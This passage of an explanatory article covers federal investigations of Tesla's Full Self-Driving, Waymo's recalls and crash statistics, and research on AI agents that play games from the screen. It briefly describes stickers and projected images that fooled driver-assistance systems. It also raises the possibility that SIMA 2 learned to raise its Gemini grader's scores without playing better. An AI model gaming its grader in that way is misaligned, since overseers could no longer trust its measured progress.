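| Turning from a lane for going straight, or the reverse | 6 | 4 | 1 |

Some complaints in the first row alleged that the car's display showed the wrong signal, which would suggest that the car failed to recognise the light. But in at least some of the crashes, the car appears to have stopped completely and then driven into the junction while the light was still red. It may have responded to a green light meant for another lane, or learned to start moving on some other cue, as researchers found in smaller networks with causal confusion. It is unclear from the published reports which explanation is right.

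Several incidents happened at the same intersection in Joppa, Maryland, which NHTSA took as a sign that the fault might be repeatable. Every car with the same software may misread a junction in the same way. Tesla has since acted to fix the problem at that intersection, but NHTSA's account does not include what Tesla changed, so it is unclear whether the fix also helps at similar junctions elsewhere.

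Because FSD requires a supervising driver, NHTSA is investigating both the violations and whether the car acts too suddenly for the driver to supervise it. Some of the lane changes into oncoming traffic appear to have given drivers little notice or opportunity to intervene. As of October 2026, Digital Trends lists no upgrade or recall in this case either.

### Driverless cars in school zones

Tesla's robotaxis, most of which have no supervisor on board, face a separate complaint. On 9 October 2026, NHTSA opened a file on a petition alleging that they speed through active school zones. The evidence so far is three social media videos and four incidents by NHTSA's count, with no crashes or injuries, according to Lambert (2026), in *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones*. NHTSA has until about 21 January 2027 to grant the petition, which would start a formal investigation,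 or deny it.

NHTSA estimated the fleet at about 1,000 cars. Lambert suspects this figure reflects the number of cars registered in Texas, some of which may not be in service. If the allegation is true, the cause could be a missed sign, an error about the zone's hours, or a policy learned from drivers who speed there, and each would need a different fix.

### The dispute over cameras, radar and lidar

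The visibility investigation revived an argument about whether Tesla should have kept its radar. The basic case for cameras is that people drive by sight, and that signs, lane markings and traffic lights are designed to be seen. Cameras capture colour and shape, which radar cannot. Musk has also argued that a car can be less safe when its sensors disagree, because the system has to choose which one to rely on.

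Radar is useful because it can measure distance and relative speed when a camera image is poor. Glare, fog and dust often hide only part of the scene from a camera, so Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* overstates the problem when it argues that they make a camera-only car essentially blind. Still, a second type of sensor is most valuable when the first has failed without the software noticing. Playtech's Romanian article *Tesla, pusă sub presiune de propriul document „Radar Saves Us”* points out that radar also has faults, including false reflections and misread objects, and that engineers have to combine its data carefully with the camera images.

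Tesla told investors in April 2025 that it had solved the glare problem with "direct photon counting", a way of processing the cameras' signal. In its July 2026 letter, NHTSA asked Tesla for a technical description of the method, test results and a list of the cars that use it. Outsiders can't judge the claim without the test results.

In the letter, NHTSA also asked for everything related to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us". The agency considers the document particularly relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of cameras. Playtech notes that the document isn't public and that its title could be literal, ironic or about one narrow situation, so the title alone does not show that Tesla regards removing radar as a mistake.

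The nine crashes show that Tesla's camera-only system failed in poor visibility and did not warn drivers in time. They don't show how many of the crashes radar would have prevented. Radar probably did not prevent some earlier Tesla crashes. In August 2021, NHTSA began examining 11 crashes in which Teslas on Autopilot, a simpler driver-assistance system, had hit vehicles at emergency scenes. Most of those cars probably had radar, because Tesla had only just begun to drop it, although better software might have made more use of it.

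### Images that fool a working camera

A clear camera image can also mislead the network. In 2019, researchers at Tencent's Keen Security Lab put small stickers on a road, and a Tesla on Autopilot treated them as a lane marking and steered towards the oncoming lane. A year later, Ben Nassi and colleagues projected pictures of people and road signs near cars for *Phantom of the ADAS*. Driver-assistance systems from Tesla and Mobileye treated some of the pictures as real.

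Both tests predate the end-to-end network that Tesla introduced in 2024, so they do not show whether current cars would make the same mistakes. But they show a weakness that a detector for glare or dust cannot address, because nothing is wrong with the image. Lidar could help with a projected pedestrian, since it would measure only flat road where the person appeared to stand. It would help much less with the stickers, because real lane markings are flat too.

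### Waymo's crash rates and recalls

Waymo's taxis have lidar and radar as well as cameras, so their record is some evidence of what extra sensors can and cannot do. A peer-reviewed study of 56.7 million miles without a human behind the wheel found significantly lower crash rates than for human drivers, according to Electrek (2026). It found about 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries.

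Waymo researchers led the study, but they compared the cars with human drivers in the same cities and published their method. Reuters reporters reviewed both companies' methods and found Waymo's comparatively rigorous, according to Carrier Management (2026). The study covers ordinary streets, so it provides little evidence about freeway driving.

The study also covers too little driving to compare deaths. Traffic in the United States kills a little over one person per 100 million miles, so even average human drivers would be expected to cause less than one death in the study's 56.7 million miles. The study also doesn't show how much of Waymo's advantage comes from its sensors rather than its detailed maps, the separate layer that checks each path, or its limited service area.

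Waymo's recalls show that a car can detect an object and still respond badly. In December 2023, two of its cars in Phoenix hit the same pickup truck, minutes apart, while another vehicle was towing it at an unusual angle. Both cars had predicted the truck's movement wrongly, and Waymo recalled their software. The junction in Joppa was another case of software repeating a mistake.

Waymo also recalled its software after its cars illegally passed stopped school buses. Besides detecting the bus, a car has to recognise its flashing lights or extended stop arm and wait as long as the law requires. Detection was probably not the difficulty, because school buses are large and brightly coloured.

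Land Line reports that on 1 March 2026, a Waymo car stopped across a road in Austin and temporarily blocked emergency crews on their way to a mass shooting. A police officer had to move it. Stopping is usually the safest response when a car's software cannot interpret a situation, but here it put other people at risk. Extra sensors would not have enabled the car to determine that it should make way for an ambulance.

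Detection errors can also persist in cars with more sensors. In 2025, Waymo recalled the software in about 1,200 cars after low-speed collisions with chains, gates and similar barriers, even though the cars have lidar and radar. ArenaEV describes two Tesla robotaxis that hit thin metal chains across parking entrances, one in Austin at 6 mph and one in Dallas at 5 mph, and concludes that the cameras cannot reliably detect such barriers. Thin barriers are evidently hard to detect with or without lidar and radar, so the two Tesla crashes are weak evidence against cameras in particular.

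### What Tesla's crash rates compare

Teslarati's *Tesla plans big safety improvements for Full Self-Driving v15* (2026) compares Tesla's published crash rates for FSD with two other rates. In this comparison, a major collision is one in which an airbag deployed.

| Driving | Miles per major collision |
|---|---|
| Teslas with supervised FSD engaged | 5.1 to 5.7 million |
| Teslas driven manually with active safety features | About 2.1 million |
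| Tesla's estimate for the average US vehicle | About 699,000 |

Cars using Tesla's FSD appear to have at least seven times fewer major collisions than the average vehicle, and 2.4 to 2.7 times fewer than manually driven Teslas. The second comparison is fairer because the average American car is older and has fewer safety features than a Tesla.

In a June 2026 letter, Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal drew on the Reuters investigation to criticise the larger figure (Office of Senator Markey, 2026). They wrote that Tesla had compared airbag crashes in its own cars with federal data on a broader category, crashes in which a vehicle was towed away.

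Suppose two fleets drive the same distance, and each has 1,000 crashes that require towing, 400 of which also set off an airbag. Counting only airbag crashes for one fleet and all towing crashes for the other would make the first seem 2.5 times safer, although their crash records are identical. According to Carrier Management, 10 of the 11 traffic-safety researchers who reviewed Tesla's method for Reuters said its statistics amounted to misleading marketing.

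The comparison with manually driven Teslas avoids the difference in the cars' age, but drivers decide when to use FSD. If they turn it on for easy stretches and drive the difficult ones themselves, FSD will have fewer crashes per mile even if it drives no better than they do. A fair comparison would match the type of road, the weather and the time of day.

### Takeovers and missing records

Crash rates for supervised FSD depend on the driver as well as the network. If FSD heads for a barrier and the driver steers away in time, there is no crash to count, though PilotNet's engineers would have counted an intervention. A low crash rate may reflect a good network, an attentive driver or both, so it is poor evidence of how the network would drive without a driver supervising it.

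When a driver takes over too late to prevent a crash, whether the crash counts as involving the driving system depends on how far back the investigators look. Tesla counts a crash as involving FSD if the system was active within five seconds of impact, while NHTSA's reporting rule uses 30 seconds and its visibility investigation uses 15. If FSD enters the wrong lane, the driver takes over, and the car hits another vehicle eight seconds later, NHTSA would count the crash but Tesla would not. However, a 30-second window can also include a crash that the driver caused after 25 seconds of manual driving.

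A driver can also override the system without switching it off. In a Texas crash that killed a 76-year-old woman in her home, federal investigators found that the driver had fully pressed the accelerator and overridden the car's driver assistance, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*. A count of crashes with the system engaged could still include this one. Law360 identifies the system as Autopilot, but Campbell (2026), in *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash*, identifies it as FSD.

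No one can calculate a crash rate from NHTSA's records alone, because companies do not have to report how many miles their systems drive. The 14 crashes in the traffic-violation case would be much more alarming over ten million miles than over ten billion. Tesla accounts for most US crash reports involving driver assistance, which Teslarati attributes partly to Teslas driving far more assisted miles than rivals' cars. NHTSA describes its reporting system as an early warning of defects rather than a way to compare companies. In July 2026, it asked Tesla for monthly mileage in each driving mode.

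Some crashes may be missing because Tesla relies on data that its cars transmit automatically, and a severe crash can destroy the equipment that sends it. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had kept it from uniformly identifying all crashes that occurred with FSD engaged, and the agency believes this could have led to under-reporting. In August 2025, NHTSA (2025) also opened an audit of Tesla's late crash reports. Tesla blamed the delays on a data-collection problem that it said it had fixed.

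The crash records also leave out near misses. According to the senators' letter, former Tesla data labellers described video of cars almost hitting children and other cars passing school buses with the stop arm extended. Such incidents could reveal a fault before anyone is hurt, but the labellers' accounts don't show how common they were.

Redactions remove much of the explanation from the remaining records. The senators wrote that Tesla was the only company that regularly withheld the details of its crashes as confidential business information. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two fatal crashes in which Teslas with driver assistance engaged were stopped in live traffic lanes. Tesla redacted the reasons they had stopped, which might have been a network error, a hardware fault or an unresponsive driver. Each would call for a different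 remedy. Tesla later released descriptions of some robotaxi crashes, including those with the chains, and ArenaEV found that human drivers had hit the Teslas in two other Austin cases.

### Finding the part that failed

A complete crash report may not show which part of a network failed. A car that hits a stopped lorry may have failed to detect it, predicted that it would move away, or chosen a bad path despite a correct prediction. In a system with separate modules, an engineer can compare their outputs. FSD can also output the objects it detects, but its steering and braking commands do not have to be based on that list. NHTSA's finding that FSD "lost track of or never detected" a vehicle is therefore strong evidence of a perception problem, but it does not fully explain why the car kept going.

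The fatal visibility crash happened on 28 November 2023, before Tesla released its end-to-end version 12 to the public in 2024. The car probably still used hand-written planning rules, so the death is better evidence about Tesla's cameras and warnings than about end-to-end driving. In July 2026, NHTSA asked for the software version involved in each crash. Without that information, nobody outside Tesla and the agency can tell how many of the nine crashes involved the newer network.

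It is sometimes uncertain whether the network was driving. On 13 October 2026, a Tesla drove through a freeway closure in Fairfield, California, and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. The driver reportedly told investigators that he had been asleep with FSD engaged, but investigators had not independently confirmed this, according to Digital Trends. Lambert (2026) reports in *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man* that Tesla's own data confirmed driver assistance was on when a Model 3 ran a stop sign in New Jersey and killed an 82-year-old man. The article's headline calls the system "Full Self-Driving/Autopilot", which covers two different products, so this doesn't establish which one was engaged.

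NHTSA has requested video, control data and planned paths from the cars in the visibility crashes, along with recreations of what the driver's display would have shown. These could show whether the software had detected the obstacle and what path it had planned. To find the cause of an error, engineers would also need to rerun the same version of the network with part of the input changed, for example with the glare removed.

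## Game agents that read the screen, 2022–2026

From 2022, several teams trained agents that receive the same screen as a human player and act through the keyboard and mouse, unlike AlphaStar and OpenAI Five. Other teams gave the screen to general-purpose AI models that had no special training in the game.

### Working out which keys a player pressed

The internet has a huge amount of Minecraft video, but behaviour cloning can't use it directly because the videos don't record which keys the players pressed. In *Video PreTraining* (2022), Baker, Akkaya and colleagues at OpenAI filled in the missing keys with a second network. Their method, VPT, has four steps:

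1. Paid players play Minecraft for about 2,000 hours while software records the screen, keys and mouse.
2. A network called an inverse dynamics model trains on these recordings to infer the player's action at each moment.
3. The inverse dynamics model labels about 70,000 hours of video from the internet.
4. A policy trains on the labelled video by behaviour cloning.

If oₜ is the frame at time t, aₜ is the action and T is the length of the clip, the two networks estimate:

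inverse dynamics model: p(aₜ | o₁, …, o_T)

policy: π(aₜ | o₁, …, oₜ)

The inverse dynamics model also receives the frames that come after the action, which makes its task much easier. If the inventory opens in the next frame, the player must have pressed the inventory key. The policy has to choose whether to open the inventory, which depends on the player's plan. A fairly small set of recordings was therefore enough to train the inverse dynamics model, which identified over 90% of key presses correctly.

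The cloned policy could cut down trees and make simple tools. Baker and colleagues then trained it further by reinforcement learning, with rewards for each item needed to make a diamond pickaxe. A penalty kept the new policy close to the cloned one, as in AlphaStar's training. The final agent made the pickaxe in 2.5% of ten-minute games. Skilled players take about 20 minutes to make one. An agent that began with random parameters, without first learning from the human videos, earned almost no reward.

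### Larger networks and causal confusion

Causal confusion can affect game policies too, since a player holding down a key in one frame is usually still holding it in the next. The original experiments used small networks, so they did not show whether larger ones would have the same problem.

In *Scaling Behavior Cloning Improves Causal Reasoning* (2026), Yue, Salia and colleagues trained their Pixels2Play models on more than 8,300 hours of human play. The models play three-dimensional games in real time on a consumer graphics card. In a simple artificial problem, deeper networks trained on more data relied more on the true cause of the correct action. The team found a similar trend in game-playing models with up to 1.2 billion parameters.

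This suggests that some of the earlier confusion came from small networks and little data. It is consistent with Codevilla and colleagues' finding that extra hours of driving worsened the inertia problem, because more data helps only if it includes situations where the misleading cue gives the wrong answer. Yue and colleagues limit their claim about the artificial problem to some types of causal reasoning, and they did not test driving.

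### How SIMA 2 learned to act

Google DeepMind introduced SIMA 2 in late 2025. It is based on Gemini Flash-Lite, a small, fast version of Google's model for text and images. It receives 720p video and has no access to the game's internal data. It outputs its actions as text, which a program converts into mouse movements, clicks and presses of any of 96 keys.

Gemini knew about games and could describe images, but it played poorly without further training. According to *SIMA 2*, the original Flash-Lite model completed 3.2% of the test tasks in the training games, and the larger Gemini Pro completed 7.0%.

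The team trained SIMA 2 on three kinds of gameplay experience:

- Most of the data came from people playing games. In some sessions, the players described their actions afterwards. In others, one person gave instructions and another carried them out, so each instruction came before the actions it caused.
- Gemini Pro added written reasoning and dialogue to a smaller set of good recordings, so that the agent would learn to connect words with actions.
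- In reinforcement learning, the agent received a starting point, an instruction and a reward for succeeding.

The team also trained SIMA 2 on some of Gemini's original training data, because a model trained only on key presses can lose its other abilities. This only partly worked. SIMA 2's scores were lower than the original model's by about 8% on a coding test, 15% on a mathematics test and 20% on a science test.

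### SIMA 2 in unfamiliar games

In the games it was trained on, SIMA 2 completed about twice as many tasks as its 2024 predecessor, SIMA 1, and nearly as many as experienced human players. It was weaker at combat and gathering resources. The human scores are somewhat low because people often ran out of time on tasks that had to be finished within seconds.

The team also tested SIMA 2 on ASKA, a game about building a Viking village, and Minecraft, neither of which was in its gameplay training. In Minecraft, it succeeded in 26 of 50 types of task, compared with two for SIMA 1. ASKA is the better test of how SIMA 2 handles unfamiliar games, because Gemini had probably learned a lot about Minecraft from the internet.

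People new to these games completed about 32% of a sample of ASKA tasks and 19% of a sample of Minecraft tasks on their first attempts. *SIMA 2* describes the agent as approaching this level but warns against reading too much into the comparison. People failed mostly because they ran out of time, while the agent failed because it explored poorly. People also learned the basics of a game within two or three tasks, so their first attempts understate how well they can play after a little practice.

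SIMA 2 could also improve by practising in ASKA without human demonstrations. One Gemini model set tasks, another scored video of each attempt from 0 to 100, and SIMA 2 trained on the results. A score of 50 counted as a pass. SIMA 2 at first passed less than a quarter of a fixed set of tasks, and eventually passed all of them.

Gemini provided both the training reward and the final scores, so SIMA 2 might have learned to get higher scores from Gemini without playing better. In a separate, more convincing test, a person gave instructions to an agent that had practised in this way. It built a shelter within an hour and got much further in the game than the original SIMA 2.

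### Which of the games are strategy games

None of the games used to train or test SIMA 2 is a real-time strategy game. ASKA comes closest because the player assigns villagers to jobs, but the player controls only one character. Most of the tests were short tasks, such as finding a campfire, rather than whole games against an opponent.

Some agents that read the screen play turn-based strategy games, which do not advance until the player acts. *SAG-Agent* (Tang, Long and colleagues, 2025) uses screenshots alone to play Civilization V, in which players build empires, and the card game Slay the Spire.

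SAG-Agent keeps a map of the screens it has seen. It links screens that look similar and records which clicks led from one screen to another. When it reaches a new screen, it first tries actions that worked on similar ones, and it finds the right button by comparing the screen with a saved picture of that button. Tang and colleagues report that, with this method, it explored more efficiently than earlier screen-only agents. Searching the map and consulting a large model take time, but the delay does no harm in a turn-based game.

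### League of Legends without a pause

League of Legends, like Dota 2, runs in real time. *LOLPlay* (Yu, 2026) tested three general-purpose models on 36 tasks in the game, each with a different champion (the character the player controls). The tasks had time limits of 5 to 20 minutes. One was to buy a particular item within seven minutes, and another was to kill an enemy champion while dying no more than once. Twenty-six of the tasks had no other champions, and the other ten had beginner-level computer opponents.

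At each step, the model received a screenshot, its instructions and a record of its last three steps. It returned one or more mouse and keyboard actions. The game kept running while the model computed its answer and the actions were carried out. A run ended when time was up, after 100 responses, or when the model signaled that it had finished or could not continue. A separate program checked the result using the game's data, which the model never received.

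Yu tested each model at three levels of reasoning effort, a setting that affects how much a model reasons before it answers. Yu ran all 36 tasks with each of the nine combinations of model and effort, for a total of 324 runs. The subgoal score in the table is the average share of a task's requirements that the model met.

| Model | Effort | Tasks completed | Subgoal score | Seconds per response | Responses per run |
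|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Low | 25.0% | 37.7% | 7.47 | 43.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Medium | 25.0% | 40.3% | 8.39 | 37.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | High | 16.7% | 33.7% | 16.67 | 27.1 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Low | 13.9% | 32.1% | 8.90 | 42.8 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Medium | 11.1% | 31.3% | 11.44 | 33.2 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | High | 11.1% | 24.0% | 10.26 | 37.4 |
| DeepSeek-v4.1-Flash | Low | 5.6% | 22.2% | 2.81 | 89.8 |
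| DeepSeek-v4.1-Flash | Medium | 2.8% | 20.0% | 3.05 | 91.9 |
| DeepSeek-v4.1-Flash | High | 0.0% | 18.1% | 4.67 | 77.0 |

The best result was nine completed tasks out of 36. Two people who had each played more than 200 matches checked the tasks under the same time limits and found that all 36 were possible. Yu does not say whether each person completed every task.

### What the models could and could not do

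The models completed the task in 40 of the 324 runs. Fourteen of these successes came from two easy tasks, reaching level 3 and reaching level 4 with 300 gold. The next table shows how often the models met different kinds of requirement.

| Requirement | Times met |
|---|---|
| Learn an ability to a minimum level | 25 of 36 |
| Reach a champion level | 52 of 108 |
| Own a particular item | 4 of 9 |
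| Land the final blow on enough minions or monsters | 10 of 144 |
| Kill an enemy champion | 0 of 45 |
| Help an ally kill an enemy champion | 0 of 27 |

The models did best at requirements that depend little on timing. A champion can gain levels by staying near a fight, and a player can choose an ability at any convenient moment. Landing the final blow on a minion, one of the weak soldiers each side sends out, requires a well-timed attack. Killing a champion is harder still, because the target moves and fights back.

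The subgoal score makes passive agents seem better than they are. In one task, the champion Malphite had to reach level 5 and die no more than once. DeepSeek's model issued 101 right-clicks, but Malphite was still at level 1 near his own base when the run ended. Malphite had not died, so the model received a subgoal score of 50%.

DeepSeek's results also show that speed alone is not enough. It responded more than twice as fast as Astra but often clicked in the wrong place. In a demonstration with the champion Lee Sin, it spent many of its 100 responses on failed attempts to buy particular items in the shop and finished at level 1, while Astra reached level 3.

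### Why more reasoning did not help

None of the three models did better at high effort than at low effort. At high effort, Astra took more than twice as long to respond, which left it fewer chances to act, and it ran out of time in 23 of its 36 tasks.

In one of Astra's runs at medium effort, a long delay made its answer useless. The champion Warwick had to kill a Voidgrub, a type of monster, and then destroy an enemy tower. Astra took 144.6 seconds to respond to a screenshot of Warwick fighting Voidgrubs. In that time, Warwick killed one and then died. Astra's answer included a click meant for the fight, but by the next screenshot Warwick was back at his base, and an inactivity warning covered that part of the screen.

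This was an extreme case, and the overall evidence that more reasoning worsens performance is weak. Each model attempted each task only once at each effort level. Astra completed four tasks at low effort that it failed at high effort, and one at high effort that it failed at low effort. If the two settings were equally good, a split at least this uneven would happen by chance about 38% of the time. The other two models also completed fewer tasks at high effort, but only one and two fewer.

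The study also can't separate the effect of delay from other effects of reasoning effort. Sol, for example, responded faster at high effort than at medium effort. A better test would repeat the tasks with the game paused while the model reasons. If the models then completed many more tasks, delay would be the main problem; otherwise, the problem would more likely be their clicking or planning. LOLPlay has a single author, so its results need independent confirmation.

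### The delay in metres

A car travelling at 50 km/h covers about 13.9 metres per second. The table shows how far it would travel during different response times. The response time for AlphaStar is its processing and communication delay.

| System | Response time | Distance at 50 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaStar | 0.11 s | 1.5 m |
| DeepSeek-v4.1-Flash, low effort | 2.81 s | 39 m |
| GPT-6 Astra, low effort | 7.47 s | 104 m |
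| GPT-6 Astra, high effort | 16.67 s | 232 m |

At low effort, Astra took about 7.5 seconds per response, 68 times as long as AlphaStar. If a child ran into the road just as Astra received an image, the car would travel about 104 metres before Astra could react. If the child appeared just after the image, Astra would first have to finish its current response, so the delay would be about 15 seconds and the car would travel about 207 metres. AlphaStar's observations were on average 370 milliseconds apart, so its longest typical delay was about 480 milliseconds, in which the car would travel about 6.7 metres.

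Yu's figures include network delays and repeated requests, so the same models would respond faster on a computer in the car. Alpamayo, which also produces language, was much faster, at 99 milliseconds per decision.

The SIMA team chose a small model for SIMA 2 and gave it a short memory to keep its responses fast. They also tried pairing it with the slower Gemini Pro, which periodically reviewed the recent video and gave SIMA 2 a new instruction while SIMA 2 kept controlling the character. In one example, the pair followed a diagram to build a campfire. The slow model can plan without stopping the action, but the fast model must still handle any surprises between instructions.

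### StarCraft II as text

Other researchers have had language models play StarCraft II from written descriptions of the game instead of its screen. *Orak* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on 12 games. In StarCraft II, each model received a list of its resources, units and buildings, and what it knew about the enemy. It then chose from 72 commands, such as training a unit or building a structure. The models did not have to find units on the screen or control soldiers individually.

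GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro won all their games against the built-in opponent, Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek-R1 won half, and GPT-5 won a quarter. Human beginners won a third. Judging by these scores, each model played only about four games, so GPT-5's single win is poor evidence that it was worse than the older GPT-4o.

In *LLMs Are Not Good Strategists, Yet Memory-Enhanced Agency Boosts Reasoning*, Wu and Hu (2026) tried to make a language model's strategy more consistent. Their agent, EpicStar, stores five games won by a hand-written program. At each moment, it looks for similar situations at the same point in those games and copies the action taken there. A language model periodically suggests further actions, which EpicStar uses when its memory contains no action to copy.

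With GPT-4o mini, EpicStar won 27 of 40 games against the built-in opponent at level five of ten, and 12 of 40 at level six. Without the language model's suggestions, it still won 24 games at level five and 7 at level six. Much of its success therefore came from copying the hand-written program. AlphaStar usually beat level seven, called Elite, after imitation training alone.

These agents may also have had unlimited time to choose each action. In EpicStar's published procedure, the game advances only after the agent chooses an action. Orak also collects a model's answer before applying it to the game, although this doesn't prove that StarCraft II pauses while the model responds. Winning a paused game shows that a model can choose a sensible strategy, but not that it can do so fast enough for real-time play.

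The models tested are old by late-2026 standards. The newest in Orak was GPT-5, released in August 2025. EpicStar used models from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4o. Wu and Hu posted that paper in August 2026, but the test runs it gives dates for are from early 2025. Newer models might do considerably better, so these results are a poor guide to what language models can do now.

### Matches that no agent has yet won from the screen

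In November 2025, Elon Musk proposed that Grok 5, a planned model from his company xAI, should play the best human League of Legends team in 2026. Grok would watch the monitor through a camera, seeing it no more clearly than a person would, and could not react or click faster than a human player. These limits would remove the advantages critics had objected to in AlphaStar.

There appears to be no public record of the match taking place by November 2026, and Yu does not mention it in a review of earlier game agents that month. The models in LOLPlay were far from ready for such a match, since none killed even a beginner-level opponent. But they had no special training for League of Legends, so their results don't show that the match would be hopeless. A company preparing for it could train a smaller, faster model on the game.

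No published evidence shows that an agent has played full games of StarCraft II well from rendered frames alone. Park and colleagues did not test StarCraft II with images only, because their written descriptions contained information that a single screenshot does not show. When they added screenshots to the text, GPT-4o's win rate fell from 100% to 50%, while the rates for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 stayed the same. With so few games, these results show only that the screenshots brought no obvious benefit.

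The farming game Stardew Valley gives a clearer comparison, because its screen shows everything the text describes. With text, GPT-4o scored 81 out of 100 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 59. With images alone, their scores fell to 0 and 8. A StarCraft II player has to read a more crowded screen and keep moving the camera to see what is happening elsewhere on the map.
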